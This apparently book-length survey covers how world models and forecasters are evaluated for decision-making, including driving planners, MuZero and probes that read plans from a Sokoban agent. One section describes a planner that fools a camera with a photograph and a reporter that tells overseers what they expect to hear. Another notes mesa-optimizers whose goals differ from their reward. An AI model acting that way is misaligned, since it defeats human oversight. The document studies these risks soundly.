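| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Overconfident planner | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
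| Underconfident planner | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Deep imitative model of the robot alone | 16 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The underconfident planner reached its goal in all 90 trials, but always too slowly. The overconfident planner had a near-collision every time the other driver failed to yield.

The contingency planner and the overconfident planner used the same trained forecaster, so an open-loop test of that forecaster would give them the same score. The closed-loop test shows that its forecasts were good enough for one way of planning but not for the other. However, the test was rather easy, because the researchers scripted the other driver and their training data included many examples of the robot entering the junction and the driver either yielding or not. Real recordings contain few examples of the riskier choices.

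### The outcomes of actions not taken

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a junction where every driver has to stop. One car wants to turn right, and an oncoming car wants to turn left into the same road. The forecaster, a learned simulation of all the drivers, predicted that the car turning right would go first, and in the recording it did. The researchers then made that car brake for five seconds in the simulation and got a second forecast. They can't check this forecast against the recording, because the real car didn't brake.

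In *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023), Chen, Karkus and colleagues give this as the reason conditional forecasters are hard to train. Some errors are obvious without a recording. The forecaster in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) often changes its forecast for other drivers sensibly when the robot's plan changes. In some scenes, though, it predicts that the other cars won't react and that there will be a collision. A viewer can see that such a forecast may be wrong but can't tell from it what a real driver would have done.

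Recordings can also mislead about actions that drivers did take. Suppose half of oncoming drivers flash their headlights to let a car turn, and the forecaster's sensors miss the flash. Of the drivers who flash, 99 per cent yield to a turning car, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 recorded encounters, human drivers turn in front of all 500 who flash and 50 of the others. In those 550 turns, 495 + 20 = 515 drivers yield, which is 94 per cent. A forecaster trained on these recordings will learn to predict that figure and will be perfectly calibrated on similar recordings. But if an automated car turns in all 1,000 encounters, only 495 + 200 = 695 drivers will yield, or 70 per cent.

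Statisticians write the two quantities as p(yield | turn) and p(yield | do(turn)), where "do" means that something other than the usual reasons determined the action. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress the same distinction in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*. A model can take an action as input and still not show how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. They argue that claims about such responses need explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by experiments or interactive simulation.

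The automated car's own logs avoid part of the problem, because they can contain everything its planner took into account. But if the forecaster wrongly predicts that drivers at one junction are unlikely to yield, the car will always wait there, and the logs will never include the turns that would show the mistake. Ordering turns at random would be dangerous, but the engineers could randomise something safer, such as how far the car edges forward, and see how drivers respond.

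Even a random experiment won't reveal a hazard that the forecaster cannot represent. If its forecasts never include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, better calibration of the futures they do include won't add one. Ma and colleagues propose measuring how often a forecaster includes the futures that would change the car's decision, but their paper reports no results.

Chen and colleagues define a check on conditional forecasts that needs no recorded outcome. If two plans are identical for the first two seconds, after which one turns and the other waits, the forecasts of another driver's behavior during those two seconds should also be identical, because that driver can't yet see which plan the car is following. They call this requirement causal consistency. A forecaster that reads the whole plan at once can fail the check. In its training data, cars mostly turned after the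 other driver had slowed down, so a plan that ends in a turn may lead it to predict that the driver slows down from the start.

### Whether video world models respond to actions

Researchers applied similar checks to video world models in 2026. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, start from the rules that movements on a flat surface obey. If f(s, a) is the predicted state after action a in state s, a model should satisfy three conditions:

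- Doing nothing changes nothing: f(s, 0) = s.
- Moving and then reversing the movement returns the camera to its starting point: f(f(s, a), −a) = s.
- Two sequences that add up to the same movement end in the same place.

They tested NWM, a leading navigation model, by estimating the camera's position from its generated video. The video looked convincing but broke all three rules. For example, the camera drifted when the action was zero. Adding a penalty for such errors during training reduced them in several models without making the pictures worse.

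These checks are easy to run because they don't require knowing the right answer, but passing them proves little. A model would satisfy all three conditions if it ignored the actions and always showed a still picture, or if it made every movement half as long as it should be. The second condition also fails for many real events. For example, pulling a hand back doesn't restore a cup that it has knocked off a table.

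*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) compares predictions with real outcomes instead. A small change in a robot's reach can decide whether the gripper grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away, but world models often predict much the same result in each case. The researchers let a robot handle objects freely while they added and recorded random noise in its movements, a kind of random variation that the headlight example lacked. Since the noise doesn't depend on the scene, a consistent link between noise and outcome shows what the movement caused.

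The researchers then trained world models to reproduce that link. If g is the noise, shifted so that its average is zero, and φ is some measured feature of the video, the average of g × φ should be the same in generated and recorded videos. If a slightly harder push moves the real cube two centimetres farther but the generated cube only half a centimetre farther, the two averages will differ, and training reduces the difference.

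They tested the result by running several robot policies inside each world model and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. For the model DreamDojo on one type of robot arm, the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.468 to 0.790 after the new training. It also rose for the other models and robots, though not always by as much. The realism of a model's video was a poor guide to how closely its success rates tracked the real ones. On a two-armed robot, DreamDojo without the new training had the best score on a standard measure of video realism but a correlation of only 0.325. Another model, Cosmos3, reached 0.694 after the new training, although its video was less realistic.

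A high correlation means that the world model ranks policies in roughly the right order, but the success rates it predicts can still be wrong. For example, a model that predicted exactly half the true rate for every policy would have a correlation of 1.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a collision in a certain kind of scene, the planner brakes every time, and 1,000 such scenes pass without a collision. An engineer who compares the forecast with the outcomes may conclude that 10 per cent was far too high and retrain the forecaster on these drives. It will then forecast almost no risk, and the planner will stop braking. The engineer's mistake is to treat "10 per cent if the car holds its speed" as a forecast of what will happen whatever the car does. Stating the condition prevents this mistake, but these drives still can't test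 the forecast, because the car never held its speed.

People can also respond to a forecast. Suppose a motorway would have a 30-minute delay if a traffic app showed no forecast. For every minute of delay the app predicts, enough drivers choose another road to reduce the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes would produce a delay of 15 minutes. The only forecast that comes true is 20 minutes, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20.

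Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if the agent made it. If a car showed oncoming drivers its forecast of the chance that they would yield, and they yielded when the number was high, then 95 per cent and 5 per cent might both be accurate. A test of accuracy would not favour either forecast, although the first keeps traffic moving and the second leaves the car waiting.

A forecast's effect on the outcome depends on more than the predicted number. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes how a prediction reaches a decision maker, including its presentation and the time available, from what people can do in response. A safety driver who sees a red warning and has a brake pedal will change the outcome more often than one who sees a small percentage. Results from testing a forecast with one display may therefore not hold for another.

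Engineers can avoid these effects by running the forecaster in the background while a person drives, and recording its forecasts without showing them to anyone or passing them to the planner. But this test covers only the actions the person chose, which brings back the problem of the headlights.

### Correct sensor readings and hidden facts

A forecast can predict every sensor reading correctly and still miss the fact that matters. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its world model predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the model predicted an image of the diamond on its stand, it scores perfectly under any rule that compares predicted images with recorded ones. A planner that searches for actions whose predicted images show the diamond in place might put up such a photograph too.

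The model's activations may well contain the missing fact, because a model that predicts the camera image step by step has to represent the photograph being put up. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, described the problem of extracting such information and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

An obvious approach is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's activations. People supply the correct answers for training, using cases they can judge. But a reporter could fit those answers equally well by translating what the activations represent about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would say. If people labelled every training case correctly, the two methods give the same answers on all of them. They differ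 only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter's answer.

More labelled examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two reporters. Opening the vault after a random sample of predictions would help, because it provides labels that don't depend on the camera. But for some questions, such an inspection is impossible or comes too late. A probe that reads a policy's activations has the same problem if its training labels come from people who can be fooled.

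## Whether a more accurate forecast gives better decisions

Suppose engineers are choosing between two forecasters for a car that is about to change lanes among ten other vehicles. Forecaster A misplaces every vehicle by 0.5 metres. Forecaster B misplaces nine of them by 0.2 metres and the tenth, a van moving into the same gap as the car, by 2 metres. B has the lower average error, at 0.38 metres. The planner accepts any path that stays at least one metre from every forecast position, so a path planned with A's forecast stays at least 0.5 metres from every vehicle, while one planned with B's could hit the van.

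Mean squared error would rank A first, at 0.25 compared with 0.44 for B, but only by luck. If B's large error were about a lorry far behind, A would still rank first, although both forecasters would then be good enough for the lane change. Neither score depends on which vehicle matters to the decision.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. An agent that learns a world model and plans with it solves two separate problems. Training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

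Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a),

the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions. Planning looks for the actions that maximise the expected sum of rewards. The rewards appear only in the planning problem, so training takes no account of them.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running body called the half-cheetah, and measured how well a planner did with each. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher log-likelihood on an expert's trajectories, though with a lot of scatter. They found no clear trend when they calculated log-likelihood on data spread across all possible situations. This is a problem for anyone who wants a general forecaster, because they would naturally test it on broad data.

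They also searched for changes to a model that would lower the planner's score without lowering the model's log-likelihood. They changed only the last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the parameters. On the pole task, where the maximum score is about 180, the planner's score fell from 176 to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements looked much the same as before except at one moment. Ordinary training may seldom produce a model this bad, but checking log-likelihood alone wouldn't catch it.

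Later work repeatedly found the same weak link between forecast accuracy and decision quality. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several types of remedy.

### How a planner exploits errors

Accuracy does guarantee good decisions if it holds for every plan. Let V be the real score of a plan and V̂ its forecast score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Then

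V(chosen) ≥ V̂(chosen) − ε ≥ V̂(best) − ε ≥ V(best) − 2ε.

Suppose the planner chooses the plan with the highest forecast score, and ε is the largest error in the score of any plan it considers. The chosen plan is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score can be at most ε too high and the best plan's score at most ε too low. A low average error doesn't guarantee this result, since ε can still be large.

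A search also tends to select plans whose forecasts are much too high. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 point and is forecast exactly. The unfamiliar plans are all worth 0, and their forecasts have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A planner that considers one unfamiliar plan wrongly prefers it to the familiar one 16 per cent of the time. With ten unfamiliar plans, the planner chooses wrongly 82 per cent of the time, and with 100, almost always. With 100, the chosen plan has an average forecast score of about 2.5 and a real score of 0.

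Researchers call this model exploitation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, propose measuring it with an "exploitability gap", which is the score a model predicts for a policy optimised against it minus the score the policy actually gets. The gap here is 2.5 points. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find an average error of zero.

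One remedy is to penalise plans whose forecasts are uncertain. If the planner subtracted 2 points from the score of every unfamiliar plan, it would make the mistake only 13 per cent of the time with 100 unfamiliar plans. But it would also reject most unfamiliar plans that really are slightly better, and it would need a reliable estimate of where the model is uncertain.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

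Another response to objective mismatch is to train the model only on what the planner needs, instead of training it to describe the world. A model is value-equivalent if, starting from a given situation, it predicts the right total reward for a course of action. In the lane-change example, such a model could leave out the nine vehicles that don't matter. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that the formal definition is relative to a set of policies, so a model may be value-equivalent for careful driving policies but predict the wrong total reward for reckless ones.

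MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, is the best-known agent built on this idea. It learns three functions:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as images of a Go board, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
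- The prediction function outputs a probability for each possible next move and a value estimate: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Each superscript is the number of imagined steps. To evaluate a line of three moves, the program applies h once, g three times, and then f, without ever producing a picture of the board.

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches one it hasn't tried from that point. It then applies g and f, adds the new hidden state to the tree, and uses the predicted value to update its estimates for all the moves that led there. On the way down, it takes the move with the highest value of

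Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average result of the move so far, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a factor that changes slowly as the search goes on. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari video games, the agent chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

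The learned probability p, called the policy prior, strongly affects which moves the search examines. Suppose two moves have equal estimated values but priors of 99 and 1 per cent. The formula doesn't select the unlikely move until the search has tried the other about 98 times, so a search with the 50 simulations used for Atari would never try it.

To train the functions, the program takes a position from a recorded game, runs the model forward for five steps along the moves that the agent actually played, and adds up the errors:

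Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)],

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, which is the final result in board games. In Atari, z is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the rest. The last term compares the predicted move probabilities with π, the share of visits each move received in the search. The policy prior therefore learns to imitate the search, which improves the next search in turn.

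No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". If two positions lead to the same rewards, values and moves, the model can represent them identically.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero, an earlier program, had been given the rules and MuZero had not. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best model-free agent. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but its learned model still worked well with far more search. When both programs had ten seconds per move, it played as well as AlphaZero, which searched a perfect model. In Atari, the gains from search levelled off at around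 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well when it chose moves from the policy network alone.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He and colleagues asked whether MuZero's model really is value-equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three, as they set them up, an action always has the same result in the same state, so the right answer for any sequence of actions is a single number. They defined the value error as

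|real discounted reward of the sequence − reward the model predicts for it|.

For action sequences chosen by the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over one or two steps and grew as the sequences got longer. Even within the five or ten steps covered in training, the model wasn't fully value-equivalent for the policy that had gathered its data.

They then took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to get clearer with more training, possibly because a policy that settles on a few actions gathers little data about the rest.

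Models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because searching deeper in a model that underrates a good strategy won't reveal that the strategy is good.

He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the policy wouldn't steer the search. They also replaced the value network with random simulated play, so that the network couldn't make up for faults in the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the policy prior restored, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

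The prior therefore seems to limit model exploitation as well as save time. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller value errors along the paths explored by a search with the prior than along those explored by a free search. The prior keeps the search close to what the agent already does, so it can limit exploitation without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

These experiments understate what the complete agent can do, because MuZero normally has its value network. With that network, planning gave substantially better results than the policy alone. He et al. also warn against applying their conclusions directly to other methods. But MuZero is a clear example of an explicit planner that searches a model people can't read and that isn't generally valid. An inspector can query the model about actions the agent would never take, but its predictions are likely to be least accurate for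 those actions.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results in driving

Driving researchers have run into a similar problem with open-loop tests. Suppose a policy steers slightly too far right, so the car drifts 10 centimetres every second. An open-loop test that compares four-second plans with a human's path measures an error of at most 40 centimetres, because each plan starts from where the human was. In a closed-loop test, the car starts each plan from where the last one left it, and after 20 seconds it is two metres off course.

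Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that different systems did best in open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from real drives. The best open-loop results came from a network whose only information about the scene was the centre line of the lane. It ignored all other vehicles but forecast the human driver's path well because people usually follow their lane. In closed-loop tests, a planner based on simple rules outperformed the learned ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, reported a related weakness in tests on nuScenes, where models rely on data about the car's own motion. Zhao and colleagues also noted this reliance.

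Those studies tested forecasts of the car's own path. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked at forecasts of other road users and found that a forecaster's accuracy on recorded data poorly predicted how well a car drove using it. The forecast changes what the car does, the car's behaviour changes what nearby drivers do, and the forecaster then has to predict situations that the recordings don't contain. Computing speed also mattered, since a more accurate forecaster may take longer to run.

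Open-loop tests have since improved. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate camera images from positions near the recorded path to test whether a system recovers after drifting, without running a full simulation. Scores from this test accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. Open-loop scores can therefore be useful, but only if researchers first check them against closed-loop results.

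### Realistic video and successful actions

In *World-In-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for video world models. In their test platform, a base policy proposes several plans, a video model generates what the agent's camera would see under each one, and another component picks the most promising plan. The agent carries out some or all of it, looks again and replans. The table gives results for a base policy that uses a vision-language model. Some of the video models were trained further on recordings of actions and the views that followed.

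| Task | Base policy alone | Best generator without further training | Best generator with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Video forecasts clearly helped with identifying objects and probably with navigation. The robot arm succeeded four more times in 200 attempts with forecasts than without, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models struggle to predict contact between objects. But a weaker base policy's success rate on the same tasks rose from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent, so the benefit depends partly on how good the agent is without a forecast.

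The most realistic video didn't always give the best results. Without further training, Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator with visually appealing output, reached 58.3 per cent on identifying objects. SVD, about a tenth of the size, reached 61.0 per cent after further training. Across models, success rose more clearly with "controllability" than with visual quality.

Zhang and colleagues measured visual quality with programs that predict how much people will like an image, without comparing it with anything real. They measured controllability by how closely the predicted view resembled the view that the action produced. Controllability is therefore a kind of forecast accuracy, and the study is evidence that accuracy about the effects of actions helps more than attractive pictures do.

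Success also depended on how the agent used the forecasts. In the navigation task, SVD's success rate rose from 43.1 to 47.9 per cent when a simple rule replaced the vision-language model that chose between plans. The rule picked the plan whose predicted view was most like the photograph. The gain was seven more successes in 144 attempts, which is weak evidence by itself, but the routes also became noticeably shorter. With SVD, success on identifying objects also rose, from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent, as the average number of simulated futures per attempt went from 3 to 11. Model exploitation may have been limited here because the search covered only a few plans, all proposed by a reasonably competent policy.

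### Matching the test to the use

Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate world models and found that papers often claim more than their tests support. They arranged the tests in eight levels by how directly each bears on decisions.

| Level | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| 1 | Does it match what happened in held-out recordings? |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
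| 3 | Does it obey basic physics? |
| 4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
| 5 | Does the model predict success, reward or value correctly? |
| 6 | Does it rank policies in the right order? |
| 7 | Do decisions improve when an agent uses it? |

A model doesn't need to pass the levels in order. MuZero's model does very well at level 7, but it produces nothing to test at level 0 and does badly at level 5 when predicting for unusual actions. For models meant to support decisions, Yu and colleagues suggest that researchers state the task, the kind of policy, the time horizon and the intended use before choosing tests. If one overall score is needed, they suggest setting it to zero whenever the model fails at level 4, 5 or 6, however realistic its video is.

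A good result at level 6 can mislead, because researchers usually measure it on a fixed set of policies. Optimising a policy inside the model can lead to situations that none of those policies reached, so Yu and colleagues also recommend searching for plans that the model overrates and carrying out the safe ones. Level 7 includes the effect of this optimisation, but its results depend on the world model, the planner, the reward estimates and the training data. If a robot improves, the score doesn't show which of these was responsible.

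*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, replaces an agent's perception with the world model's predictions and measures how much of its real performance the agent keeps.

Yu and colleagues accept that simpler scores may be good substitutes where someone has checked that they track decisions, and that the most informative tests are often impractical. To compare two actions from exactly the same state, researchers have to return the environment to that state, which is easy in a simulator but sometimes impossible outside one.

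### What a task-weighted forecast gives up

If average accuracy is the wrong target, designers could weight training toward the errors that affect decisions. Lambert and colleagues tried this on the pole task, giving each recorded transition less weight the further it was from an expert's path. The agent needed less data to learn the task. But when they kept the data too close to the expert's path, performance fell, because small disturbances pushed the cart into situations the model hadn't learned. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance.

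The weights also depend on the task. For a car that stays in its lane, the vehicle in front matters most. If the designers later allow it to change lanes, a van approaching from behind in the next lane may matter more, and the forecaster will have learned to neglect it. Lambert and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they took models trained to balance the pole with the cart at the centre of its track and used them to plan for other positions. The planner succeeded near the centre but did worse further away, where the models had little training data.

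*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that a mismatch between the model's training and the agent's goal is often acceptable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

This matters for oversight because a separate forecast was favoured largely because people could test it once and then use it with different objectives. Rhinehart could add a penalty for potholes without retraining because his model produced positions, which the planner could compare with a map. A model trained only to predict rewards and values needn't represent positions at all. An inspector also couldn't tell from its predicted value for a turn whether it puts the oncoming driver's chance of yielding at 95 or 99.5 per cent, and the same is true of a policy's value estimate.

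Designers can avoid some of this loss by training the forecaster to predict physical quantities and using decisions only to choose between forecasters. For each recorded scene, they would run the planner once with the forecast positions and once with the real ones, and compare how the two plans score against what happened. In the lane-change example, A would score better than B on this test. If the designers changed the penalties, they could run the comparison again without retraining anything. Like other open-loop tests, this one wouldn't cover manoeuvres that other drivers react to, so the designers would still need closed-loop tests for those.

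## Whether a plan can be read from a policy that has no planner

The DRC, which Guez and colleagues trained to play Sokoban, solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, even though it has no world model or search procedure. It may therefore be computing a plan in its activations.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in a DRC with three layers and three ticks (rounds of computation) per move. They searched its activations for concepts a planner would need and watched how those concepts changed as the network computed. They then altered the concepts to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

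### Probes for two concepts

Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance what the network might represent. A move in Sokoban affects only the agent's square and its neighbours, so they expected a plan to consist of facts about single squares. They chose two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
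- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one.

Each concept has five possible values for a square: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so nobody can know it until the level ends. The researchers ran the trained agent on 3,000 levels, recorded its activations at every step and labelled the squares from what had happened. The labels therefore didn't depend on human judgement, unlike those for the reporter in the diamond example.

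They used linear probes, which give each value k a score

wₖ · g,

where g is a list of activations, wₖ is a list of learned weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe chooses the value with the highest score. Each layer of the DRC has 32 numbers per square, so a probe that reads one square has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A probe this small can't solve Sokoban by itself. If it predicts the agent's route well, the network must have done most of the work.

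Bush and colleagues tested the probes on another 1,000 levels. Accuracy would be a misleading score, because "never" is the right answer for about 80 per cent of squares in the case of the agent's own movements. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of squares labelled "up" that really are "up") with recall (the share of "up" squares that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

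The table gives the macro F1 for each layer, calculated by averaging the paper's separate F1 scores for the five values. A probe that always predicted "never" would score about 0.18. The baseline is a probe of the same kind that reads the board instead of the activations.

| Concept | Area read | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
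| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak, since a single square of the board doesn't show where the nearest box is. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, but it still scores far below the probes that read activations. Those probes gained much less from the larger area than the baseline did, so the network seems to store most of the information about a square at the matching position in its grid of activations.

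Someone inspecting the plan would still see mistakes. The best one-square probe for box pushes finds about 92 per cent of the squares with a given direction. If its errors were independent, it would identify every push in a ten-push route only 43 per cent of the time. In the examples that Bush and colleagues drew, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, but many routes had a missing or wrong arrow. Errors were more common in the agent's own path than in the paths of the boxes. Most errors disappeared within a few moves, which suggests that the network had not yet finished its plan.

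### Plans that form between moves

To see whether the plan improves with more computation, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 ticks with an unchanged board. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks, so the activations increasingly matched what the agent later did. Versions of the agent saved during training showed that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its final layer represented the two concepts fairly well.

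They then drew the decoded routes tick by tick. In one level, the decoded plan was at first to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got behind it to finish the push or reach another box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method in which searches from opposite ends meet in the middle.

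The drawings are weaker evidence than the probe scores, because Bush and colleagues designed the levels to give clear pictures and chose which examples to show. Some levels were unlike the training data, but the network still formed sensible routes when there were extra boxes or when a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious path.

### Steering the agent

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent relied on the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations for a square:

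g → g + wₖ.

Adding the weights for "never", for example, makes the network represent that square as one the agent won't use again.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Each set had 25 designs with their rotations and reflections. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed that direction. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

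| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied a lot between sets, so disturbing the network can sometimes be enough to send the agent the long way round. The probe weights worked much better in every layer. In the examples the researchers drew, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as one would expect if the agent were following the plan. Each level offered only two main routes, so the experiment doesn't show that an engineer could make the agent follow any plan they liked.

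### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler way to read a DRC of the same design, without training a probe. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They looked through all 96 channels and found that many correspond directly to a direction of movement. A high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

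The researchers classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the agent and the boxes. Of the other 37, some marked targets or the next move, and 21 had no clear meaning. To check the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the latest board. Erasing the path channels' memory reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. Erasing the memory of only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

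Some path channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent later moves. The network needs both when two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has left the square, and then the short-term channel represents it.

The researchers could also trace how the network builds a route. A convolutional network updates each square by applying a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to that square and its neighbours. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. In an idealised version of the process, the network first activates "push right" at the box and at the square just before the target. One kernel then extends the route forwards from the box, another extends it backwards from the target, and the two parts meet at the middle square.

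If a wall blocks the route, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels carry the negative value back along the route and cancel the last few steps, which lets another route develop. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and soon only the slightly stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

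These kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. The researchers tested their account by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level. The researchers also found the same mechanisms in four other DRCs they had trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with probes as ways of changing the agent's next move. Over 10,000 recorded steps, changing the box-movement channels produced the intended change 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and a probe 20.7 per cent. They say probes do worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

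Even with this detailed account, an inspector can't tell how much the agent values a route. Training deducted 0.1 points from the reward for each step, but the strength of a path channel doesn't reflect a route's length. The agent tends to choose the shorter of two routes because the network finishes building it sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer one. They describe the DRC as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The agent's learned preferences differ from its training reward, though they consider the differences benign.

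### Plans and activations compared

An explicit planner's plan may still be easier to use. Chung and colleagues compared four agents in Sokoban: MuZero; Thinker, which learns for itself how to use a world model; the DRC; and IMPALA, which they class as non-planning. For each agent, they trained a separate predictor network to forecast what the agent would do over the next five steps. In one task, the predictor had to predict all five actions, with no partial credit. In the other, it had to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen square, which was coloured blue but had no effect on the game.

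The predictor always received the current board and action. It could also receive information from inside the agent:

- For MuZero, the simulated sequence of moves that its search had visited most.
- For Thinker, all its simulated sequences and a summary of its search.
- For the DRC, its hidden states at every tick.
- For IMPALA, the activations of its last convolutional layer.

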